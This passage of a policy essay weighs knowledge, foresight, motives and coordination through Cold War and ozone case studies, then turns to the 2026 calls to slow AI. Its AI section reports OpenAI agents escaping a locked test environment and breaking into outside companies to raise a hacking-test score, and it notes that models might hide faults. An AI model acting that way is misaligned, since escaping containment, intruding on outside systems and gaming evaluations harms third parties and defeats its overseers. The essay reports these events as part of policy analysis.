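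More knowledge would hardly have stopped him. His advisers had already warned him, and much of what they did not know would have strengthened the case for the bomb. For instance, they weren't sure it could work. In 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, and Oppenheimer later testified that the new programme was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue about it.

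Foresight was not obviously missing either. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a 1950 strategy paper, quotes a recommendation to Truman that raised the question of whether a programme to find out if the bomb was feasible would prejudge the decision to build it. The scientific advisers had already pointed out that only a full test would show whether a design worked, so finding out meant building one. Truman's advisers had therefore foreseen this especially awkward form of Collingridge's dilemma.

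Better motives would have changed the American decision. Fermi and Rabi wrote that no ethics that respects human dignity, including the dignity of people in an enemy country, could justify using the hydrogen bomb. If Truman had agreed, he would probably have renounced it. But the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on the bomb since 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and continued the Soviet program. The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the first American test. Without American competition it might have taken longer, but it would almost certainly have succeeded.

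The physicist Herbert York later reviewed the dispute in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and concluded that the committee had been basically right. In November 1952 the United States tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, so its retaliation could have been devastating even without a Super. This supports the committee's view that restraint would have been safe for the United States, but it doesn't show that restraint would have kept other countries from building hydrogen bombs.

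To achieve that, both countries had to hold back. A ban on tests would have been enough, because neither government could have relied on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested, and the commission believed it would detect the first Soviet explosion. In 1963 the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and relied on their own instruments to detect violations. In 1949 five of the thirteen advisers and commissioners wanted some approach to Moscow, but Truman made his decision without one. Stalin might well have refused or cheated, so the odds of success were poor. Still, coordination is the only element that could have stopped both programmes without first changing both leaders' character.

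### Submarine B-59, October 1962

The captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 had minutes to consider his decision, compared with Truman's months. Four diesel submarines had left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) points out that the American crews hunting the submarines did not know about these torpedoes.

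On 27 October the US Navy found B-59. According to a chronology that the National Security Archive compiled from ships' logs and published histories, the destroyer *Beale* dropped practice depth charges at 4.59 pm. Half an hour later the *Cony* dropped five hand grenades. B-59 surfaced at 8.50 pm because its batteries were running low.

Ord's *The Precipice* gives the best-known version of what happened aboard the submarine. In this version, Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, who held half of the firing key, agreed. But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard, so the captain needed his consent too, and Arkhipov refused. The surviving accounts are much stronger evidence that the situation was dangerous than that a launch required all three men's consent.

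Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, says Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready while the submarine was under water. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes about four hours of explosions close to the hull, temperatures of 45 to 50 degrees, and men fainting from the foul air. Savitsky, unable to reach Moscow, gave the order in a rage, shouting that the war might already have started. In Orlov's account, which mentions no vote, key or veto, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

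Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the crisis happened on the surface. In an interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), he said that American planes and searchlights convinced Savitsky he was under attack. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signaller with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. By this account, the order never reached the torpedo officer.

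The historian Serhii Plokhy tells a similar story of a signaller stuck in the hatch with his searchlight. His book *Nuclear Folly* also draws on the memories of the navigator and the officer in charge of the torpedo launchers. According to Peace News, both say that Savitsky gave the order, then changed his mind and surfaced. There may therefore have been two orders. George Mason University puts the order at about 5 o'clock, nearly four hours before B-59 surfaced, which fits Orlov's account but not Ketov's. Arms Control Wonk's review of Plokhy's book, *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes an order under water and a second alarm on the surface. It credits part of the escape to Gary Slaughter, a 23-year-old American ensign who signalled an apology by searchlight. According to the review, Plokhy does not confirm that the officers voted.

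The supposed hero's only public account, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997), settles very little. He signs as the brigade's former chief of staff but says nothing of his own part, and he uses the word "nuclear" only to quote a newspaper headline he disliked. He says the captain might have dived by instinct when a plane fired its cannon, and that nobody would then have asked whether it was shooting at the submarine or past it.

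Savitsky would very probably not have given the order if he had known that there was no war and that the explosions were signals. Other people knew both facts. On 24 October the United States had notified the Soviet Foreign Ministry that four or five harmless explosions meant a submarine should surface heading east. The Soviet captains say they never received this notice. According to the chronology, which relies here on a later history, their headquarters informed them the next day, but the crew of B-59 still took the explosions for an attack at first. A notice alone may therefore not have been enough for exhausted men, and a working radio link to Moscow would have been better.

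Foresight at naval headquarters would have removed the danger earlier. The planners gave a nuclear weapon to crews with poor communications, in boats that were not built for tropical water. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that such conditions may have led commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once. A lock that opened only with a code from Moscow would have stopped even an angry captain from firing the torpedo. Better coordination between the navies would also have helped, mainly by giving the crews information they lacked. The two governments set up a direct communications link in 1963 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 1972.

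Better motives would have made the least difference, since Savitsky bore no one malice and thought he was defending his crew in a war. If we reverse the test and remove Arkhipov from the submarine, the result depends on which account is right. In Ord's account, the captain and the political officer could then have fired the torpedo by themselves, though Ord allows that Savitsky might not have gone through with it. In Orlov's, Savitsky might have calmed down anyway. In Ketov's, Arkhipov had time to act because, by luck, a man got stuck on a stairway.

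### Nuclear winter, 1983

The facts Savitsky needed existed but had not reached him, whereas nobody had the facts about the climatic effects of nuclear war until the early 1980s. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from the fires could darken the sky. Sagan and four colleagues calculated the cooling in a paper published in December 1983. Ord recounts in his 2020 essay that they had been modelling the climates of other planets and saw that soot might rise above the rain clouds and stay there for years. The world might cool by more than five degrees on average, and places far from the sea by tens of degrees. Summer frosts could then ruin the harvests.

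This was a failure of foresight as well as knowledge, because earlier researchers could have investigated the smoke from burning cities. They knew from Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima that bombed cities burn. Yet when the American National Academy of Sciences studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war in 1975, it considered dust and damage to the ozone layer and largely overlooked smoke.

The discovery had little immediate effect on policy. Sagan urged both sides to cut their arsenals below the level that might trigger a nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was possible but uncertain, and that it strengthened the case for existing policies. The number of warheads kept rising until 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev later said the finding spurred him towards disarmament, which is some evidence of influence. But he also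 had a failing economy and wanted better relations with the West, and the deepest cuts came after the Cold War ended.

If scientists had made the discovery in 1953, it would have mattered most to a government tempted to strike first. Such a government might hope to avoid retaliation by destroying all its enemy's missiles on the ground, but the smoke from its own attack would still reach it. Knowing this would have made even a successful first strike much less attractive. It would have done less to limit the build-up of weapons, because both governments already expected a nuclear war to ruin them and meant their weapons to prevent one. They could have read the finding as proof that deterrence would work even better.

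The hydrogen bomb decision provides a rough check. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that the radioactivity from perhaps ten Supers might pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent, and that it hoped to have a tentative answer soon. Like nuclear winter, this was a warning that a country's own weapons could cause worldwide harm, yet Truman went ahead within three months. The fear also seems to have been exaggerated. If each Super had 1,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, ten would total about 150 megatons, and countries later exploded some 440 megatons in atmospheric tests. The tests harmed people's health but did not make the air generally dangerous.

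Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider found a milder effect, often called a "nuclear autumn." Smoke from the burning Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 also stayed lower and affected the climate less than Sagan had feared, although oil-well fires may be a poor guide to burning cities. But in 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that 150 million tonnes of soot from an American–Russian war would cool the world by seven or eight degrees. A related study in 2022 estimated that more than five billion people could starve after such a war.

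More than forty years after the idea appeared, nobody knows how large the effect would be. The dispute is now mostly about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would rise that high than Robock's group had assumed. In 2025, the US National Academies reported large uncertainties at every step, from how much of a city would burn to how farmers would respond.

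Earlier knowledge might therefore have made governments more afraid to strike first, but it would probably not have stopped them from building large arsenals. Better knowledge might still change policy now, particularly in countries whose people would starve even though they took no part in the war.

### The ozone layer, 1974–87

Knowledge had a far greater effect in the case of CFCs, gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. World production fell, then rose again as other uses grew.

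In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. In September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine became public only after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the hole had not been a main factor in the talks. The governments acted on a forecast of harm before anyone had proved it, as Jonas recommends, though they risked losing some money rather than an industry they could not do without.

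Several features made the agreement easier than one on weapons. The most important was that the United States, the largest user of CFCs, stood to gain from cutting them whatever other countries did. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the country about $21 billion by 2075. The benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in. In the earlier example of two states, by contrast, each did better by building, regardless of what its rival did.

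A few companies also made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it said it could probably develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. After that, a worldwide rule threatened its business much less than a purely American one. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. Because members could tighten the rules without negotiating a new treaty, they could begin with modest cuts and move to a complete phase-out when the evidence grew stronger.

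Every member of the United Nations has since joined the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Cheating has happened, but it leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

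Because this case ended well, the test is whether it would have ended badly without each factor. Without the 1974 hypothesis, nobody would have had a reason to restrict CFCs. In a later simulation led by NASA scientists, CFC production grew by 3 per cent a year and about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. That might not have ended humanity, but it would have been a disaster. If the hypothesis had existed but governments had been unable to agree, the United States and a few others would probably have cut their own use while the rest of the world increased theirs. Success therefore required both knowledge and coordination, but not unusually good motives, since the American government could justify the treaty by its own citizens' interests and DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes.

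### The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1972–92

The Biological Weapons Convention had only one of these advantages, wide support. It opened for signature in April 1972. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and in the following years set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

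In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme. By Alibek's account, they went on to build a much larger anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. More research or a better forecast of the danger would hardly have changed the leaders' minds, because they had just seen a small version of the disaster they were preparing.

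Knowing that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme might have done more to weaken the Soviet one. Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had really ended it. If they had been certain, the Soviet programme would have lost its main justification. It would still have had some supporters, because ambitious biologists had found that military work brought them money and new laboratories.

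Inspectors could have supplied that certainty, but the convention did not provide for any. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited several of the laboratories. Their hosts had cleaned up and prepared cover stories, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines and left convinced that the work was offensive. Regular visits from 1975 would probably have made a programme of that size very hard to hide, though a smaller one in a few military laboratories might have escaped notice.

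Good faith would have been more effective still. The hydrogen bomb was legal, and each side feared that the other would build it. In this case, the Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme after promising to stop, even though their main rival had stopped. Honest leaders who trusted the treaty even moderately would have closed the programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and ordered an end to it, which shows how much a change of leader could do, although several military laboratories never opened to foreign inspectors. Only a small group needed better motives, since most Soviet citizens did not know about the programme. The case therefore supports Kemp's complaint about secretive power better than it supports a general theory of human nature.

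### Comparing the cases

| Case | What people knew | What was lacking | Remedy that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The weapon's power and the likelihood of an arms race | A way for both countries to hold back together | A ban on tests, which each side could monitor |
| Submarine B-59, 1962 | The Americans knew that the explosions were signals, and Moscow knew about the torpedoes | Knowledge on board, and foresight at headquarters | Reliable radio, agreed signals and a lock on the torpedo |
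| Nuclear winter, 1983 | The effects of blast and fallout, but not of smoke | Knowledge of the climate, and the foresight to study fires | Earlier research, with a limited effect on policy |
| Ozone layer, 1974–87 | From 1974, a plausible but unproved danger | Until 1987, an agreement among the countries that made CFCs | The Montreal Protocol, with its trade restrictions and fund |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972–92 | The danger of leaks, and the treaty's ban | Good faith in the leadership, and a way to detect its absence | Inspections, or honest leaders |

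The five cases suggest that coordination and knowledge mattered more than motives. Coordination would have helped in four of them. It was decisive in protecting the ozone layer and was the best hope of preventing the hydrogen bomb. Knowledge was also necessary for protecting the ozone layer, and it would probably have prevented the order on B-59. Motives mattered most only in the Soviet programme, and even there inspectors might have achieved much of what better motives would have.

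None of these readings covers all five cases. Coordination comes closest, but no treaty could have dealt with smoke that nobody had thought about. Wisdom as a virtue of humanity as a whole seems to fit every case, since a prudent and united species would have studied the fires and banned the bombs. It fits because such a species would have had the knowledge, the agreements and the motives all at once. The test can't assess that reading, because supplying the virtue would change everything the test is supposed to hold fixed.

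Five cases are also far too few to show how much each element matters in general. If coordination were decisive in 30 per cent of dangerous episodes, a random sample of five would include exactly two such episodes about 31 per cent of the time. If it were decisive in 60 per cent, the sample would include exactly two about 23 per cent of the time. Finding two such cases in five is therefore weak evidence about whether coordination is a minor problem or the main one.

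The five cases are also not a random sample. They are famous and well documented, and humanity survived all of them. Four concern weapons that states built during the Cold War, when hostility between two governments was bound to make failures of coordination common. None involves a small group that wanted to kill as many people as possible. In cases involving terrorists with engineered viruses, motives and access would matter much more, and treaties between states much less.

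## Whether to raise wisdom or slow technology

Societies can close the gap between power and wisdom by gaining wisdom or by limiting their power. Governments protected the ozone layer by giving up a technology, which reduced their power. But they first had to agree to give it up, and if wisdom is understood as the ability to coordinate, that agreement was itself a gain in wisdom. Slowing other technologies often requires some of the missing wisdom too.

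### Joy's case for relinquishment

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) made the best-known case for limiting power. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large plants, but he expected that knowledge alone would let individuals do comparable harm with the new technologies. Unlike a bomb, the products of these technologies might also copy themselves, as an engineered microbe can after somebody releases it.

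Joy rejects other solutions. If people fled into space, most of humanity would stay behind, and the settlers might take their problems with them. He thinks defensive shields would be as dangerous as the threats they are meant to stop. One engineer had proposed an immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy harmful ones, but Joy replies that nothing could stop it from attacking living things by mistake. He concludes that the only realistic choice is relinquishment, which means not developing the most dangerous technologies, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

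Joy sees humanity's failure to agree on its goals as a greater fault than ignorance. He writes that the future would be much less dangerous if people could agree, as a species, on what they wanted and why. He adds that discussing this would be easier if humanity had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years. This collective wisdom is close to Ord's idea of a virtue that belongs to humanity as a whole. The lack of agreement is also a difficulty for Joy's proposal to give up some technologies, because a species that can't agree on what it wants will find it hard to agree on what to give up.

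Joy's main precedent is the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The United States saw that these weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them ends up arming its enemies. This reason for stopping holds whatever other countries do. It did not persuade the Soviet Union, which expanded its own programme, but Soviet scientists had no new American designs to copy. A government can close a military programme by order, but thousands of companies work on genetics and robotics for profit. Joy admits that checking on them would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

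A reply that appeared within weeks, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment "unrealistic". Later events also cast doubt on whether anyone could have chosen the right things to relinquish. Joy thought it quite likely that within twenty years engineers would learn to build molecular assemblers, machines that make almost anything atom by atom, but nobody has built one. In 2020, two of the first vaccines against Covid-19 used engineered genetic material inside particles of fat about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide, so genetic engineering and nanotechnology, two of the fields he feared, helped to end a pandemic. Joy wanted to give up only what was too dangerous and would hardly have banned vaccines, but in 2000 nobody could have said exactly which experiments would lead to these vaccines.

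### Ord's case for working on wisdom

In his 2020 podcast interview, Ord said that it would be extremely difficult for humanity to slow technological progress, and added, "I don't recommend that we try." One of his reasons was the rivalry between countries. The other was that few people were thinking seriously about humanity's long-term future, and he thought that if they argued against technology, they would waste their efforts and annoy the people they needed to convince. He wanted them to work on wisdom instead, including institutions that overcome rivalry between countries.

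Such institutions would also make it possible to slow technology down. Ord's argument from rivalry is therefore a strong objection to slowing it before they exist, but a weak one afterwards.

Even without them, a country that is ahead can slow down a little. Suppose it leads by nine months and halves its pace while its rival carries on at full speed. The rival draws level after 18 months, in which the leader has done nine months' work and so gained nine months for safety. However much the leader slows, the time it gains before the rival catches up equals its original lead, which is then used up. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, where everyone knows everyone's capability, halving the gap between the leader and the runner-up also halves the winner's level of safety.

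Thorstad's simplest model, in *High risk, low reward*, gives another reason to prefer wisdom, provided that the wisdom lasts. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth in this century only is worth a tenth of a century of human life. Cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth about 0.56 of a century, more than five times as much. A pause is closer to a cut in this century only, while a durable institution could reduce the risk in every century. Thorstad doubts that an institution founded today, or its successors, could last long enough to reduce the risk in the very distant future.

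### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed a compromise in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought governments probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on something like a self-copying machine could be fatal. But governments might affect the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and slowing dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. For example, they could pay for vaccines, sensors and protective equipment now, and delay research that would help someone make a biological weapon, so that the defences would already exist if the weapon eventually came.

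This requires people to know which technologies protect, and asteroid deflection shows how hard that can be. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan tells the story of Camarina, an ancient Sicilian city whose people drained a marsh they blamed for a plague. An enemy army then marched in over the dry ground. He and the astronomer Steven Ostro feared that an asteroid deflection system could backfire in the same way, because it could also be used to push an asteroid toward Earth.

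In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in 1,000,000 over the next century. A perfect system for deflecting them could not reduce the risk by more than that. If ten states could operate such a system, and each had more than a 1 in 10 million chance per century of causing extinction with it, by malice or by accident, the system would do more harm than good, and nobody could establish that a government's chance is lower than that.

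Misuse also seems very unlikely, because the attacker would die too, the asteroid would take years to arrive, and other countries could see it coming and push it away again. Present technology is far too weak as well. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the orbit of an asteroid's moon about 160 metres wide, but an asteroid 10 kilometres wide has roughly 240,000 times the volume. So the risk the deflector removes and the risk it adds are both tiny, and nobody knows which is larger. If experts can't tell whether a device with one simple purpose raises or lowers risk overall, they will find it much harder to tell for a whole field of biology.

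But governments can treat the parts of asteroid defence separately. A telescope that finds dangerous asteroids gives decades of warning and can't move any of them. Sagan and Ostro wanted governments to search for asteroids first and not to build a deflector early. Governments can often divide a field this way by asking whether an invention would do much harm in the hands of a careless or hostile person. A deflector would, while telescopes, better masks and tests that detect a new virus in sewage clearly would not. Missile defence is a doubtful case, because a country that trusts its shield may be more willing to strike first.

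### The calls to slow AI in 2026

When Ord gave his interview, few people with influence over a powerful technology wanted to slow it, but that changed in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test of hacking skill. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said afterwards that slowing AI development might be necessary to give society time to adapt.

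A week after that disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It opens by warning that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress (text from the blogger thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The signatories' main request is for Washington to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" when AI development is automated (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They asked for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

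This is nearly what Ord recommended, although it comes from people who are willing to slow technology. They assume that humanity lacks coordination and the knowledge of how to check that everybody is keeping an agreement.

In January, Amodei called it untenable to slow AI substantially, but in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for the change. AI has begun to help build its successors, which could make it advance faster than people can learn to control it. He also thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the ones that escaped at OpenAI could take over much of the internet. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with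 authoritarian ones.

Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are a "gold mine" for such research, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is Collingridge's dilemma applied to AI: by the time researchers have something worth studying, the companies have investors, customers and rivals that make slowing down expensive.

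The US government rejected the AI slowdown that CEOs had called for. Two days after their call, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving. These objections call for different answers. Better evidence might persuade a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, but one that fears losing to China needs an agreement it can verify, or some other assurance that China won't overtake it.

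At the end of September, six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A few days later, Trump dismissed calls to cooperate with China, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the two countries had by then agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The latest step was a meeting on 3 December that set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal controls and a first review by a committee of each board by the end of January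 2027. The administration has chosen to improve how the companies supervise themselves, and none of these measures limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

### How much time the proposals would buy

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because he believes companies can build it safely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the most specific rule, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily begun with a 14-day wait.

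Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the slowdown Amodei proposes absurdly small. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei to be proposing 50. He now thinks Amodei is proposing 85, and says the driver needs to stop. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Nobody knows the real number, so the table also shows the total delay for three and twelve generations.

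| Wait after each model | 3 generations | 6 generations | 12 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 90 days | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

These are upper limits, because a company can keep working with its older models during the wait. With six generations, the proposed law could provide roughly the extra year that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, while Anthropic's own rule provides less than a quarter of that time.

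Another assumption behind the fog analogy is that drivers learn nothing about the edge until they go over it. Amodei thinks that developing AI slowly reveals dangers in advance, since weaker models misbehave in smaller ways first. The escape of OpenAI's agents is some evidence for his view. But relying on such warnings would be rash, because a more capable model might hide its faults until it could do serious damage.

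Some politicians want to go as far as Joy. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The ban would mean relinquishing one technology, chosen in advance, while leaving existing AI systems in use.

### People who warn of the danger and keep building

The heads of the AI companies have described the danger of their technology in detail, and they continue to build it. Unless they don't mean what they say, a lack of knowledge alone can't explain why they continue. If people endangered themselves only because they didn't know what their technology could do, those who understood the danger best would be the first to stop.

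Some observers think the executives don't mean their warnings. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed draft papers to sell shares to the public, and that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, runs a company that had raised 20 billion dollars to build more AI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the September essay was marketing, though he chooses to take it at face value. A warning can advertise a product by showing investors how powerful it is. If the executives don't believe their warnings, their conduct is evidence about their honesty and doesn't count against the knowledge reading.

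Their sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their writing is. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says no incident forced it to. The delay is a real disadvantage in a close race. But the company also reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 internal security problems, so it may have had its own reasons to delay. The 1,200 employees are harder to dismiss as a marketing campaign, though many of them probably own shares in their companies.

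If the warnings are sincere, the best explanation is the one Altman and Amodei give, that a company achieves little by stopping alone. This supports the coordination reading but does not clear anyone's motives, since a person can be caught in a race and also enjoy being ahead in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi suggests a useful test, asking Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. Someone kept from pausing only by rivalry would say yes, while someone who says no wants the technology for other reasons. In Amodei's case those could be good reasons, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

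A defender of the knowledge reading can still make the narrower claim that the companies know there is a danger but don't yet know how to make a powerful AI system reliably do what people intend. Amodei hopes to use the extra time to learn how. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and thezvi reasonably asks how the company would find that out.

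### Where the remedies conflict

AI might supply some of the missing wisdom. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people should speed up uses of AI that help society handle dangers. Their examples include systems that make forecasts, help groups reason well, and search for agreements that rival parties could accept and verify. Such tools would address knowledge and coordination, and they might arrive much sooner than new institutions. But good forecasts can also help a general plan a surprise attack, and a system that understands what a rival wants can help deceive that rival. The best tools may also need the most capable models, which Amodei wants to slow. His exception for safety work would let companies use a new model for some of these purposes during the waiting period, if a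 regulator could distinguish those uses from ordinary development.

Research on safety can add power too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, hoping to help make AI safe. The method later made chatbots much more useful, which brought in customers and money and intensified the race. The researchers learned something about control, so the work may have been worth doing, but even someone who wanted only to raise wisdom would have raised power as well. Joy's remedy has the opposite problem. If nobody may build a technology, Amodei's "gold mine" stays closed and nobody can study the technology's faults.

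Secrecy can contain dangerous knowledge, but it also keeps the public ignorant. AI companies face this trade-off with their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If a company publishes them, outsiders can examine and improve the model, but criminals can also remove its safeguards. Willison (2026) describes a letter in defence of open weights that appealed to the long tradition of learning from and building on existing technologies. Anthropic did not sign it and said it had never sought a ban on open weights, but Amodei stressed the danger that people would misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Sagan wanted citizens to be able to judge such claims for themselves, which they can't do if the relevant information is kept from them.

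Outside evaluators are a partial solution, since a few people can examine a company's secrets and report whether it keeps its promises. Joy wanted something similar, with new legal protection for trade secrets so that companies would accept inspections. But the public then has to trust the evaluators, and the evaluators need real access. In thezvi's judgement, the companies have given them less access than promised, to protect their intellectual property.

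The usual objection to slowing down at home, that a rival will catch up, may be weaker than it looks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. This effect would not fully protect the American lead, since China has capable researchers of its own. Amodei therefore wants to combine slowing with limits on the export of advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those limits may preserve the lead, but they also make it harder to win China's trust for the global agreement that is the last step of his plan.

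Finally, extra time is useful only if people use it to develop what is missing. Ord's *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century, and its other risks add up to a little under 9 per cent, or about 0.09 percentage points per year. If safe AI would end all those other risks at once, delaying it by a year adds about 0.09 percentage points of risk. If researchers use that year to cut the risk from AI from 10 to 9 per cent, the reduction is about eleven times the added risk. If they waste the year, the delay only increases the total risk.

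How long a delay should last depends on which kind of wisdom is missing. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei plans to spend the time on making AI systems do what people intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. These are all forms of knowledge, and a year or two may be enough to make progress on them, but it may not be enough for a treaty. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The Montreal Protocol took thirteen years from the first warning, even though it dealt with products as ordinary as spray cans and refrigerators. If the fault lies in people's motives or in humanity's character as a whole, moral enhancement or cultural change could take generations. Only a permanent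 ban would allow that much time, and the one that Casar and Sanders propose would bind American companies but not their rivals abroad.
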